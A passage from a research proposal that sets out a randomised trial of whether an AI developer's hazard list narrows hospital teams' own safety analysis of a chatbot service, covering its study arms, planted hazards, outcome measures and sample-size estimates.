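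After making its own first pass at identifying hazards, the hospital would do better to use a model from another developer and give it a description of the service but not the system card. How staff use the AI may also matter. An exploratory analysis in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became less varied when the AI led the work or offered suggestions, but not when it asked them questions. A nurse may therefore find a question such as "What happens to an urgent message at two in the morning?" more useful than a list of 50 more hazards.

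### A trial that would answer the question

A randomised trial could test directly whether a developer's hazard list narrows what deployers look for. Teams that deploy AI in hospitals would all analyse the same fictional chatbot service, with the same total time and the same basic facts about the model. Only the developer's list and when teams receive it would differ.

| Arm | At the start | Halfway through |
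|---|---|---|
| No list | Facts only | Nothing new |
| List first | Facts and the hazard list | Nothing new |
| List second | Facts only | The hazard list |
| Assumptions first | Facts and the developer's assumptions | The hazard list |

Comparing "list first" with "no list" would show whether the list narrows the search, and comparing it with "list second" would show whether a first pass without the list is worth the effort. The fourth arm would test whether people think more freely when given assumptions than when given conclusions.

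The researchers would build the service with a working chatbot, staff rotas, policies and sample messages, and plant 40 hazards in it. Some hazards would be in the model, some in the setting, and some would arise only from the combination of the two. For example, the chatbot might tell users that a nurse is always available, while the rota shows that the line closes at ten.

The list would have two complementary versions, as in the experiment by Kämmer and colleagues. Each would contain half of the hazards of each type, which makes the comparison fair but the list less realistic, since a real developer would know far more about the model than about the rota. A smaller follow-up could use a real system card.

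The main outcome would be the share of unlisted planted hazards that each team found. The researchers should also report the total found by the team and developer together, the result weighted by severity, the false alarms, and the time spent. A panel would have to rate severity before the trial began. Teams could also estimate how many hazards they had missed, which would show whether a list makes people overconfident.

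Song's automatic scoring could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and it counted correct reports of unplanted errors as false alarms. In this trial, two people who don't know which arm a team was in should judge whether each entry describes a planted hazard. Experts should also assess the remaining entries, because the planted hazards include only those the researchers could think of.

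The trial would have to be large. Suppose teams without a list find 50% of the 20 unlisted hazards and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%. If results within a team are moderately alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), they would need about 56 teams in each of the four arms, or 224 teams. A first trial with only the "no list" and "list first" arms would need 112 teams. Detecting a drop of five points instead of ten would take about four times as many teams, so the researchers should decide beforehand how small a loss would still matter to a hospital.
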